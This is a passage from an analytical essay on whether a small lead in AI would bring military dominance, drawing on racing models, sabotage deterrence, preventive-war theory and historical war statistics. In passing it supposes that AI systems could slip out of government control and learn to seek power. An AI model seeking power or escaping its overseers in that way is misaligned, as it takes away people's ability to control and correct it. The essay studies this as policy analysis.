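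He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, with doublings that shorten as described above, the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, for example by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, also explores how rapid progress could turn a small initial lead into a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the scenario predicts a race between the United States and China without endorsing one.

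Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage from an AI lead would overcome even nuclear weapons, which otherwise let a weaker state deter a stronger one. He says better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the nuclear weapons, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. The same rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let about three through. If each interception succeeds independently 99 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping all 300 is about 5 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 74 per cent. A government would have to risk its cities on a system it had never tried against a real attack.

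The claim isn't absurd, since a first strike on the launchers would leave fewer missiles to intercept. But it requires near-perfect results from several new systems at once, and the other side can respond. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) suggests that the United States prepare many means of retaliation that don't share weaknesses. A lagging nuclear power could do the same, although the paper warns that this could start an arms race.

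### What erodes a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first in AI would make a state dominant. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level, the owner of the best AI can dominate a rival just one level below. Dominance may instead require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. A state would then need a very long lead, and they give several reasons to think that long leads are hard to get.

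Diminishing returns could keep an AI lead from growing. If each improvement requires more data and computing power than the last, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that better training algorithms might overcome this limit. They also argue that an intelligence explosion might leave no government in control of its own AI systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

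A rival could close the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has a copy can run the model, given enough chips and engineers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, on which only level five would stop the most capable states. Aschenbrenner warns in Situational Awareness that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by being less cautious. He concludes that laboratories need much better security. Until they have it, the risk of theft is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would last.

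Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It is slower than stealing the weights, but it works without espionage even if the owner keeps them secret. In 2023, a Stanford team spent about $600 on a project that trained Meta's model Llama further on answers from an OpenAI model. Elbaum compares this with the $82,000 cost of training Llama, which is misleading because the Stanford project started with Llama. A follower still has to build or borrow a good base model, so export controls on chips keep some of their effect.

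Copying can stop a lead from growing even if the leader always has more resources. The leader who doubles every five months gains $1/5 - 1/6 = 1/30$ of a doubling each month on a follower who needs six. If the follower closes 5 per cent of the gap each month by copying, the two effects balance when the gap is two-thirds of a doubling, and the ratio of leader to follower settles at 1.6. Without copying, the ratio reached 3.9 in two years and kept rising. The 5 per cent is an invented figure, and copying at a fixed rate would not keep up with an intelligence explosion.

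Freely available models narrow the gap as well. Generous and colleagues, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, consider open models not far behind proprietary ones and note that the United States can't control what other countries release. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons in AI companies and arrange a period of exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release. Outsiders couldn't distil the models during that period because they couldn't query them. But other American companies, including most military suppliers, would also have to do without a model for as long as it was held back.

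### Thresholds that could upset deterrence

A lead that never grows could still matter a great deal if crossing some technical threshold changes the military balance and one side crosses it first. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper for OpenAI, examines this possibility using interviews with senior American national security officials and experts. Its main example is submarine detection. Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because an enemy can't find them all and so can't prevent retaliation.

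The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines and keep them in service until late this century. If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of the 12 submarines goes on its first patrol, sensing would be about 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected when that submarine retires.

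The tenfold speed-up is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues report work on AI that separates submarines' magnetic traces from background noise, and on AI that searches for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive detectors easier to deploy. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough in such superconductors when they wrote. Generous and colleagues offer a precedent from biology. At the rate of improvement between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the most complex protein structures would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, until the 2070s. But AlphaFold is software, and finding submarines also requires sensors spread over an ocean.

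The time needed to build hardware limits what a few months' lead could achieve. If one country discovers a new detection method seven months before another but both need five years to build the network, the first country's network will be working seven months earlier. If the other country learned of the discovery, it would have years to prepare, for example by putting more missiles on land. The surprise could be much worse if the first country kept the discovery secret or built its network faster. A threshold in cyber operations would be more dangerous for a country slightly behind, because an attacker can use new software within days.

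Pruet and colleagues describe another threshold in planning, which arises because some moves look good for several steps before they go wrong. If the trap appears at the eighth step, a planner who can see only seven steps ahead will miss what a planner who can see eight would avoid. A small difference in computing power could then have a large effect. The idea suits chess better than war, where both sides may miss the trap because they have bad information. Several of the people they interviewed thought that adoption would matter more than the models themselves. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

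### Racing and the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, summarises the usual account, in which states arm themselves because no higher authority can punish an attacker, and their weapons make their neighbours more suspicious. AI adds to the problem because the same data centre can train a model for hospitals or for cyberattacks, and a rival has trouble telling which from outside.

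*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this fear as a game. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between zero and one, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get $1 - e$, where $e$ measures how much they mind losing. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

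Suppose there are two teams who know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning would be worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Losing is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower is content to lose as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means the leader can afford a safety level of at most

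$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or full safety if $\Delta$ is larger than $e$. If each side thinks that the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, $e$ is 1. A leader who is ahead by 0.1 then accepts a 90 per cent risk of disaster, and one who is ahead by 0.6 accepts 40 per cent. If $e$ is only 0.5, the risks fall to 80 per cent and zero.

In this game a narrow lead is much more dangerous than a wide one, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a two-year lead would leave time to pause for safety and a two-month lead would not. But the danger also depends on $e$. If the loser ends up with only slightly worse software, $e$ is close to zero and even a narrow lead leaves room for full safety. Both sides will cut corners on safety if they believe the loser will be dominated, even if that belief is false. In the game, the danger can also rise when there are more teams and when teams know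 more about each other's capabilities, so openness may not calm a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler game with two states to argue that racing is not the dominant strategy. In the view they want to refute, each state gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because dominance is doubtful.

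That is true only in the strict sense. Against a rival that holds back, racing and restraint are now both worth 3, but against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. A state that doesn't know what its rival will do still loses nothing by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race. In 2025 they did not think an all-out race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models and many developers were publishing theirs. They therefore feared that talk of a race could create one. They also propose agreements with inspections and penalties, which would make racing less attractive. They leave open whether a catastrophe would be worse than losing. If it would be, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that races.

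### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that is behind could also attack the leader's AI. Pruet and colleagues think its incentive to do so depends on how quickly the benefits of AI arrive. If they arrive gradually, the weaker state would lose more by attacking than by staying behind. But if a sudden jump would put it at the leader's mercy, it may see attacking as the less harmful option.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can disable the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing data centres. If all the major powers expect this, none has much reason to try. The paper presents this as a description of a situation that may soon exist, not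 a call for attacks. Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones, so such attacks are at least possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the threat of sabotage would work for long. Sabotage can stop a large data centre, but better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Companies will also protect their projects better, perhaps with AI that finds and fixes their software flaws. Even in open wars, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. If sabotage stops working and missiles are the only option left, a false report about what a rival is training could start a war between nuclear powers.

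Deterrence also requires both sides to know what will trigger an attack. An invasion is easy to recognise, but when AI improves every few months, no single training run clearly marks the start of a bid for dominance. Each government has to believe that its rival regards a certain level of AI as intolerable and will act on that belief. A government that thinks AI is an ordinary technology may pass that level without noticing.

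Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject the idea entirely, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of war, and they can't tell which risk is greater. Even a temporary halt would give researchers time to work on safety. But states might train their AI to outwit and police their rivals, and such systems could learn to seek power. If the threat of sabotage worked, the leading state could not count on turning a small lead into a decisive one.

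### Preventive war

War is hard to explain if governments are rational, because both sides suffer losses. If they roughly agree on how a war would end, they could divide what is in dispute accordingly and avoid those losses. Fearon argues that they may fail to do so when one side is getting stronger. The rising state might promise to take only a fair share, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is powerful. The declining state may then attack while its chances are still good. Even if it does not expect to be attacked later, it has reason to fight now because it would otherwise have to accept peace on bad terms.

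Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a province. Each values next year's revenue at 0.9 of this year's, which is the discount factor, so the revenue for all time is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. The winner of a war gets everything, and fighting costs each side 1, or 10 per cent of the stake. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but expects its rival's AI to reduce this to 20 per cent next year and to keep it there. If it fights now, it can expect

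$$0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4.0$$

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that the rising state can credibly offer instead. This year it can give up all the revenue, which is worth 1. From next year it would win a war 80 per cent of the time and could expect $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$ from fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less than 7. The rest is 3, and the declining state has to wait a year for it. The best possible peace is therefore worth

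$$1 + 0.9 \times (10 - 7) = 3.7$$

This is less than 4.0, so the declining state attacks. If it expects its chance of winning to fall only to 45 per cent, the rising state could get 4.5 by fighting next year. The best peace is then worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5.5 = 5.95$ to the declining state, which gives it a strong reason not to attack. In general, Powell finds that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides together save by not fighting. With these numbers, war follows if the declining state's chance of winning will fall below about 23 per cent.

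A small expected shift therefore doesn't cause war in this example, but the result depends on several assumptions, including that the declining state gets as much as its rival can credibly promise. In Fearon's own version, the rising state makes the demands and leaves the declining state only what it could get by fighting. The declining state still gets 1 this year, but much less after that.

| Chance of winning next year | Value of fighting now | Best possible peace | Peace if the rising state sets the terms |
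|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.0 | 5.95 | 4.15 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| War if the chance falls below | | 23% | 43% |

If the rising state bargains that hard, a fall of about seven percentage points is enough to start a war. A smaller shift is also enough when war does less damage. If each side loses only 1 per cent of the stake by fighting, fighting now is worth 4.9, and even the best possible peace is worth less than that once the chance of winning falls below 42 per cent. Some experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that AI would make war less politically damaging for governments, which in this model would make them more sensitive to small shifts.

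The shift also has to be fast to cause war. If the chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 per cent in equal steps over six years, war doesn't break out in either version, because each year's loss is small enough for the rising state to compensate. If both countries' AI improves at the same exponential rate and the ratio stays at 2.2, the balance doesn't shift, so a constant lag gives the follower no reason to attack early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's argument to warn of a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. That warning depends on the follower expecting a large and sudden loss of power.

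Compensation is harder if the stake is a source of power. If a state hands over a mountain pass instead of a year's revenue, for example, its rival can fortify the pass. Powell shows that states can avoid war over such territory by making a series of concessions, as long as each one shifts the balance of power only a little. If fighting destroys a fifth of the stake, a single concession would make war certain only if it changed the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

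The calculation also assumes that both governments agree on the odds. In this example, if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 per cent, no division gives each of them what it expects from war. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50 per cent, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate without revealing how it planned to fight. Military AI creates the same difficulty, because a state that demonstrates a cyber weapon helps its enemy block it.

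Fearon treats the advantage of striking first as a separate cause of war. If each side loses 10 per cent of the stake by fighting, no peace is stable when attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points compared with waiting for the enemy to attack. AI that speeds up targeting could produce such an advantage, as in the example of the two missile fleets. But Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often starts wars on its own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not conclude that this made war unavoidable.

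He also thinks that fear of a rival's growing power mostly makes war more likely in combination with other causes. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and this made them more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

A rising state can reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. An AI leader could do the equivalent by sharing models or computing power. Distillation and open models have a similar effect without anyone's consent, because a follower that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. Export controls and better security at AI laboratories protect the lead, but they also make the follower somewhat less confident of catching up.

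## Statistical studies of past wars

In the bargaining theories of Fearon and Powell, a government weighs war against peace by estimating its chance of winning. If that chance closely matched its measurable strength, a government could estimate how much a small lag in AI would lower its chance. Political scientists have compared measures of strength with the outcomes of disputes and wars over two centuries, and the most common measure hardly predicts who wins.

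### The usual index of national power

Most statistical studies of war measure power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. The dataset behind it, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers the years from 1816 to 2022. It records each state's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state's score is its average share of the world total:

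$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the amount of component $k$ that state $i$ has, and the lower sum runs over all states. To compare two rivals, researchers usually divide one score by the sum of both. If one state has a score of 0.12 and the other 0.04, the first state's capability ratio is 0.75.

The index suits the world of 1914 better than today's because it counts steel production but has no component for chips, software or the quality of training. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone adds about 0.09 to its score. The data also contain errors. A mistyped figure for the size of Russia's armed forces in 2000 once gave the country a score of 0.11 instead of 0.05.

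In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of disputes between states. They took disputes between 1816 and 2007 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and sorted the outcomes into a win for either side or a stalemate. Forecasts that used the capability ratio were barely better than a forecast that gave every dispute the same odds, based on how often each outcome occurs.

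They then gave a combination of machine-learning methods the six components for each state separately, and tested the forecasts on disputes left out of the training data. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, explains that the resulting score is the probability that one country would win if the two fought. These scores improved on the benchmark about ten times as much as the capability ratio did. The raw data therefore contain useful information that the index loses by averaging, but the ratio's improvement was so small that ten times as much still leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Most of the disputes ended in stalemate and never became wars, so the test is better evidence about crises than about long campaigns.

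More elaborate indices may not help. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites a RAND study for the US Army which found that complex formulas almost always ranked countries in the same order as a single variable such as GDP. Machine learning has moderately improved forecasts of how many people die in a war. In *Predicting the costs of war*, the best model beat a benchmark without predictors by 25 per cent and a linear model by 9 per cent.

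### Rich armies and small advantages

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) measures a country's resources but not how well its army uses them. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley, 2010) measured effectiveness in 381 battles fought since 1900 by dividing the attacker's casualties by the defender's. The side with the higher income per person consistently did better, even after the study controlled for troop numbers, education, culture and form of government.

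Beckley's main estimate gives a rough idea of how much a small advantage is worth. Assuming he used natural logarithms, the table below compares other attackers with an attacker exactly as rich as the defender.

| Attacker's income per person | Fewer attackers lost per defender lost | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher than the defender's | 4% | 2–7% |
| Twice the defender's | 27% | 12–40% |
| Four times the defender's | 43% | 20–60% |

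A 10 per cent lead in income brought an improvement of about 4 per cent, so a small economic advantage produced a proportionally smaller military one. Income is a rough proxy for technology, since richer armies usually have better equipment as well as better supplies and medical care. If AI works like these other advantages, a small lead in it should have a small effect on casualties.

Adding income to Beckley's analysis raised the share of the variation it explained only from 42 to 46 per cent. Troop numbers made no detectable difference to the casualty ratio, as Lanchester's linear law predicts but his square law does not. Beckley also included tanks, aircraft and artillery, but he counted both sides' weapons together, so his figures can't show whether the better-equipped side did better. When he measured development by energy use or steel production instead of income and controlled for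 culture, its effect was no longer statistically significant.

He thinks this is because a poor country can buy modern weapons but struggles to maintain them and practise with them. Soviet T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its tanks in storage except for special exercises. In the mid-1930s, Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but because its industrial base was weak, it entered the Second World War with biplanes half as fast as Allied aircraft. A government that buys military AI could have the same trouble if it lacks the engineers to keep the systems up to date.

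Eight years later, Beckley's *The Power of Nations* examined the total power of states rather than battles. It argued that GDP and population are misleading because they include resources that a country needs just to feed, police and protect its own people. Beckley roughly measured the remaining, or net, resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. A country of a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year has the same GDP as one of 50 million who each produce $40,000, but the smaller country scores 20 times higher. He found that this measure predicted the winners of disputes and wars better than GDP or CINC. It helps explain why Britain repeatedly defeated China in the nineteenth century, although China's economy was at first much larger.

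Both versions suggest that a rich country has advantages in war that a rival can't cancel with one good technology. Neither supports the idea that a few months matter, because net resources change over decades.

### When the weaker side wins

Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's strength, judged by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71 per cent of them. The weaker side's share of victories rose from 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 per cent after 1950.

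Arreguín-Toft attributes many of the weaker side's victories to strategy. The strong side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, but the weak side won 63 per cent of the time when they fought in different ways, as when guerrillas avoided battle with a regular army. The strong side could usually win the battles it managed to force, but the guerrillas only had to last until the strong side's government gave up.

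The trend after 1950 also reflects a change in the kind of war. Many of the later conflicts were colonial wars or interventions, in which the strong side had less at stake and could withdraw. A war over a great power's own territory might end differently. But these odds are for sides with at least a fivefold advantage, so a lead of a few per cent seems unlikely to decide a war by itself.

### Biddle's case for skill

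Biddle, in a line that Beckley quotes, calls the indices "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". His *Military Power* (2004) offers an explanation. By 1918, artillery and machine guns had made it suicidal for massed troops to cross open ground. Armies responded with what Biddle calls the modern system. Small units move independently from cover to cover while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and infantry, tanks and artillery work together. Defenders spread out in depth and keep reserves.

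In Biddle's theory, a skilled force exposes few targets, so even much better enemy weapons have little to hit. Mistakes by a less skilled force become more damaging as enemy weapons improve. The value of a technological lead therefore depends on the skill of the opposing army.

Biddle tested the theory on battles for which it and the usual measures predicted different outcomes. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines in France with roughly the same technology as their opponents, after years of failed offensives on both sides. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen in Operation Goodwood with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had. They lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through, because the Germans had prepared a deep defence and the British tanks advanced with too little infantry. Biddle also used statistical tests and computer simulations, but the battles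 are his clearest evidence.

Lawrence Freedman questioned whether Biddle's theory explained wars or only battles. Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen doubted that warfare had changed as little since 1918 as Biddle thought. Skill is also hard to measure in peacetime, and a historian who already knows who won may find skill on the winning side. Beckley objects that skill itself depends on wealth, because training uses up fuel, ammunition and officers' time.

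Biddle's theory may be vulnerable to AI because it relies on cover. If AI combined heat, radar and radio signals well enough to find dispersed troops, it would undermine the use of cover that made skill so valuable. It would mostly hurt armies that were already making mistakes if it could find only vehicles parked in the open.

### The Gulf War of 1991

The American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait is the usual example of a technological gap deciding a war, and Aschenbrenner uses it as his model for an AI lead. Biddle counts about 240 coalition dead among 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. He calculates that Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, also a famous victory, was more than ten times higher.

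According to Beckley, the best forecast of American losses against Iraq was three times too high, the next best was six times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Analysts had counted Iraq's tanks and soldiers, and Iraq had many of both. The errors show that these counts were a poor guide to American losses, but not which factors the analysts had missed.

There is good evidence for crediting technology, because the United States had sensors and navigation equipment and Iraq had nothing comparable. Thermal sights on American tanks could find Iraqi vehicles through darkness and blowing sand, often before the Iraqis could see anything. Satellite navigation let whole divisions cross a desert that had no landmarks, and airborne radar tracked moving Iraqi columns.

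Biddle argued in the journal *International Security* in 1996 that technology alone could not explain the result of the 1991 Gulf War. American marines in M60 tanks, an older design, also suffered very few losses. The Iraqis made errors that a competent army would have avoided. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the mounds revealed the tanks' positions but did not stop shells. They also often failed to post sentries far enough forward to give warning.

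Biddle examined the battle of 73 Easting, in which nine American tanks and their supporting vehicles destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing any of their own. Analysts had recorded the fight in enough detail to rerun it in a computer simulation. When they removed the Americans' thermal sights, or gave the Iraqis proper positions and warning, American losses rose sharply. Biddle concluded that the gaps in technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects, because the Iraqis' exposed positions made the better American sights so deadly.

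Thomas Keaney replied in the same journal that Biddle had given too little weight to the almost six weeks of bombing before the ground attack, as did Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts in a joint reply. By the time the ground attack began, many Iraqi soldiers had deserted or were ready to surrender. Biddle answered that thousands of armoured vehicles had survived the bombing, and that some Republican Guard units had fought back and still lost almost every engagement. Biddle's simulation covers one tank battle, so it is stronger evidence about that battle than about the whole campaign.

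One war can't settle the dispute because the technological gap and the skill gap appeared together. But neither explanation implies that a small lag in AI would lead to a similar defeat. If technology won the war, the gap was 20 to 30 years by Aschenbrenner's own estimate. If the combination won it, a comparable victory would also require an opponent as badly trained as Iraq's army. The political result was also limited. Iraq left Kuwait, which was the stated aim, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

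### First movers and imitators

Past inventions give a better idea of how long a military lead lasts. Beckley notes that Germany needed only three years to build its own version of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. *Dreadnought* outclassed all older battleships and made them obsolete, including Britain's own, which were the most numerous. Britain stayed ahead of Germany by building more of the new ships rather than by having the idea first.

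The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did. During those years it still tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The American lead did not prevent this, partly because the United States was slow to turn the invention into a usable force. In mid-1948 it had only about 50 bombs, none of them assembled.

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains who copies an innovation and how fast. Adoption takes money, though less if the technology also has civilian uses. It can also require a force to change its training, career paths and idea of its main task. Innovations that require a lot of money or organisational change spread more slowly and give the first adopter a longer advantage.

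An expensive innovation that fits existing habits, such as a larger warship, helps states that are already rich, while a cheap one that requires a new kind of organisation can change which states are most powerful. Horowitz gives the example of suicide bombing, which costs very little. Newer militant groups adopted it quickly, but older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not, partly because they had established ways of operating.

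AI's place in this scheme depends on how it is used. Recognition software for a cheap drone costs little and may require only a new kind of unit. An AI command system that takes decisions away from staff officers threatens careers and established procedures, including those in today's US forces. Horowitz's theory implies that a lead in drone software would be short-lived, while a force that had reorganised its command around AI might stay ahead for years.

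In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying weapons has become much harder since the time of *Dreadnought*. A fighter of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while a modern one has about 300,000, and a tiny flaw in one part can ruin the whole design. Engineering teams learn much of how to prevent such flaws only through experience, so stolen blueprints don't contain that knowledge. Their main case is the J-20, China's stealth fighter, which in their view remained inferior to the American F-22 despite years of espionage and heavy spending. Beckley similarly argues that modern weapons work only as part of a network of sensors, satellites and command centres.

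One fighter aircraft is a narrow basis for a general rule, and a rival doesn't always need to build an equal. China can use missiles, which are easier to build, to threaten the airfields and tanker aircraft that an F-22 depends on. AI models also differ from jet engines because a stolen copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies better to the supporting systems and data, such as secure data links and years of labelled sensor recordings. A country could therefore catch up quickly in models but still take a long time to develop the military systems that use them.

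In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity bring the largest gains to the country that spreads them through its whole economy, which may not be the one that invents them. Germany led in much of the new science of the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through more industries, and over decades it became the leading economic power.

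Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the same idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power*. Electricity gradually changed communications, submarines, factories and much else, and no single electrical weapon decided the military balance. If AI follows this pattern, the number of competent users and maintainers will matter more than who has the best model in a given month. The comparison could fail if AI systems can do much of the engineering and training themselves. AI's spread would then depend less on the slow-growing supply of skilled people, and an early lead might be worth more.

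### Seizing small territories

National power may matter least in what Dan Altman calls a fait accompli, when a state seizes a small piece of land before anyone can respond. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he counted 112 such seizures since 1918, but only 13 cases in which a state obtained territory by threatening its owner. He later found that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare after 1945, while smaller seizures continued. The attackers often chose places with few people and no garrison, where they could hope to avoid war.

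In such a contest, the forces that can arrive within hours matter more than steel production or total population. Argentina could reach the Falkland Islands quickly, which let it take them in a day in April 1982 from a garrison of a few dozen British marines. Britain had to send a fleet about 8,000 miles, but it recovered the islands after ten weeks because it was much stronger overall and willing to fight.

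A small lead in AI could plausibly matter more in a quick seizure of territory than in a long war. If software cut the time needed to detect a landing force and send troops from a day to half a day, a defender might reach an island first. But an attacker can use the same software to find an unguarded stretch of coast, and a defender can often achieve more by stationing a company of soldiers there than by using better software. Altman's data show that opportunities for such seizures exist, but they don't record which side had better technology, so they can't show whether AI would decide the outcome.

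### Wars that governments avoid

The link between capability and victory is weak partly because of choices governments make before a war. If both sides can see who would win, the weaker one usually concedes. Suppose 100 disputes arise, and in 80 of them one side is so much stronger that the other concedes. The remaining 20 become wars between sides of similar strength, and the side with the higher capability score wins ten. A researcher who studied only those 20 wars would conclude that capability does not predict who wins, although it had settled 80 of the 100 disputes.

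This selection makes the record less reassuring for a country that falls behind in AI. The lag might never cause it to lose a battle but could still force it to make concessions. Carroll and Kenkel reduce the problem by including disputes that stopped short of war, but their data can't include demands that nobody resisted. Selection also works in the other direction. Beckley notes that many wars begin because both sides are too optimistic, so cases in which someone misjudged the military balance are overrepresented among wars.

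Statistics on how wars start also depend on the researcher's choices. Using data from 1816 to 2014, *The Balance of Power and War* shows that the stronger country in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation. When the same analysis ignores who started it, unequal pairs are less likely to fight. Both findings could be true if unequal pairs seldom fight and the stronger side usually starts the fights they do have, though the chapter presents them as a contradiction. The effects are tiny. By the first estimate, doubling a country's relative power raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6 per cent.

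The data also predate the kind of AI that armies now use. Beckley's battles end in 1982, and Carroll and Kenkel's disputes end in 2007. The armies in these studies needed years to replace their equipment, whereas a drone force can install new software overnight. A lead in software could therefore appear and vanish within a single campaign, too quickly to show up in an index with one score per year. The evidence on organisation probably carries over better, because officers still need time to learn what a new system does well and when to ignore it.

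## Budgets, contracts and fielded systems in the United States and China

The United States leads China in AI models and military spending, so if better AI leads to faster military adoption, the United States should be adopting it faster. Whether it appears to be depends on what analysts count. Strategies, budget requests and calls for bids show what a military plans to do, contracts show what it has agreed to buy, and only figures such as users, missions flown or units trained show what it uses. Most public figures on military AI cover plans or purchases, and for China almost all of them do.

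### Money

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the overall American budgets in the table below. China also publishes a defence budget, but most outside analysts think it leaves out a good deal. The Pentagon estimates China's spending in its annual report to Congress on Chinese military power, most recently in December 2025. The Pentagon has an interest in a high number because the report supports its budget requests, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which has no such interest, estimated $314 billion for 2024, within the Pentagon's range.

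Nobody outside China knows how much of this goes to AI, and the best attempt to find out is old. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected the procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. According to the summary in DefenceTalk's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence (AI) Efforts*, about 1.9 per cent of the public contracts concerned AI or autonomy. CSET's spending estimate is a minimum, because the records exclude secret contracts.

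| Figure | Amount | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence budget, 2026 | about $1 trillion | Steckler, August 2026 | money approved |
| US defence budget, 2027 | $1.5 trillion | Steckler, August 2026 | a request |
| US autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Pentagon budget, June 2025 | a request |
| US Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 | about $54 billion | Pentagon budget, April 2026 | a request |
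| Chinese official defence budget, 2026 | about $275 billion | Chinese government, March 2026 | money approved |
| All Chinese military spending, 2024 | about $300–380 billion | Pentagon, December 2025 | an estimate |
| Chinese military AI, 2020 | at least $1.6 billion a year | CSET, 2021 | an estimate from contracts |

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a new Pentagon office that received only about $225 million the year before. Most of the $54 billion depends on a special spending bill outside the regular defence budget, so it is a poor guide to what the forces will have in 2027. Comparing it with the Chinese figure for AI would also be misleading, because the American request would pay for whole drones and boats, while the Chinese estimate is six years old and covers only contracts that CSET could identify as AI.

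### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It combines the results of many tests into one score and measures how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's earlier score. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Scharre's figure of about three months is below that range, so the estimate depends on the method. The Pentagon's report of December 2025 concludes that Chinese developers narrowed the gap in language models during 2024.

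Epoch compares released models, so the real gap is larger than its comparison shows if American companies are holding back much stronger models, or if Chinese developers tune theirs to do well on public tests.

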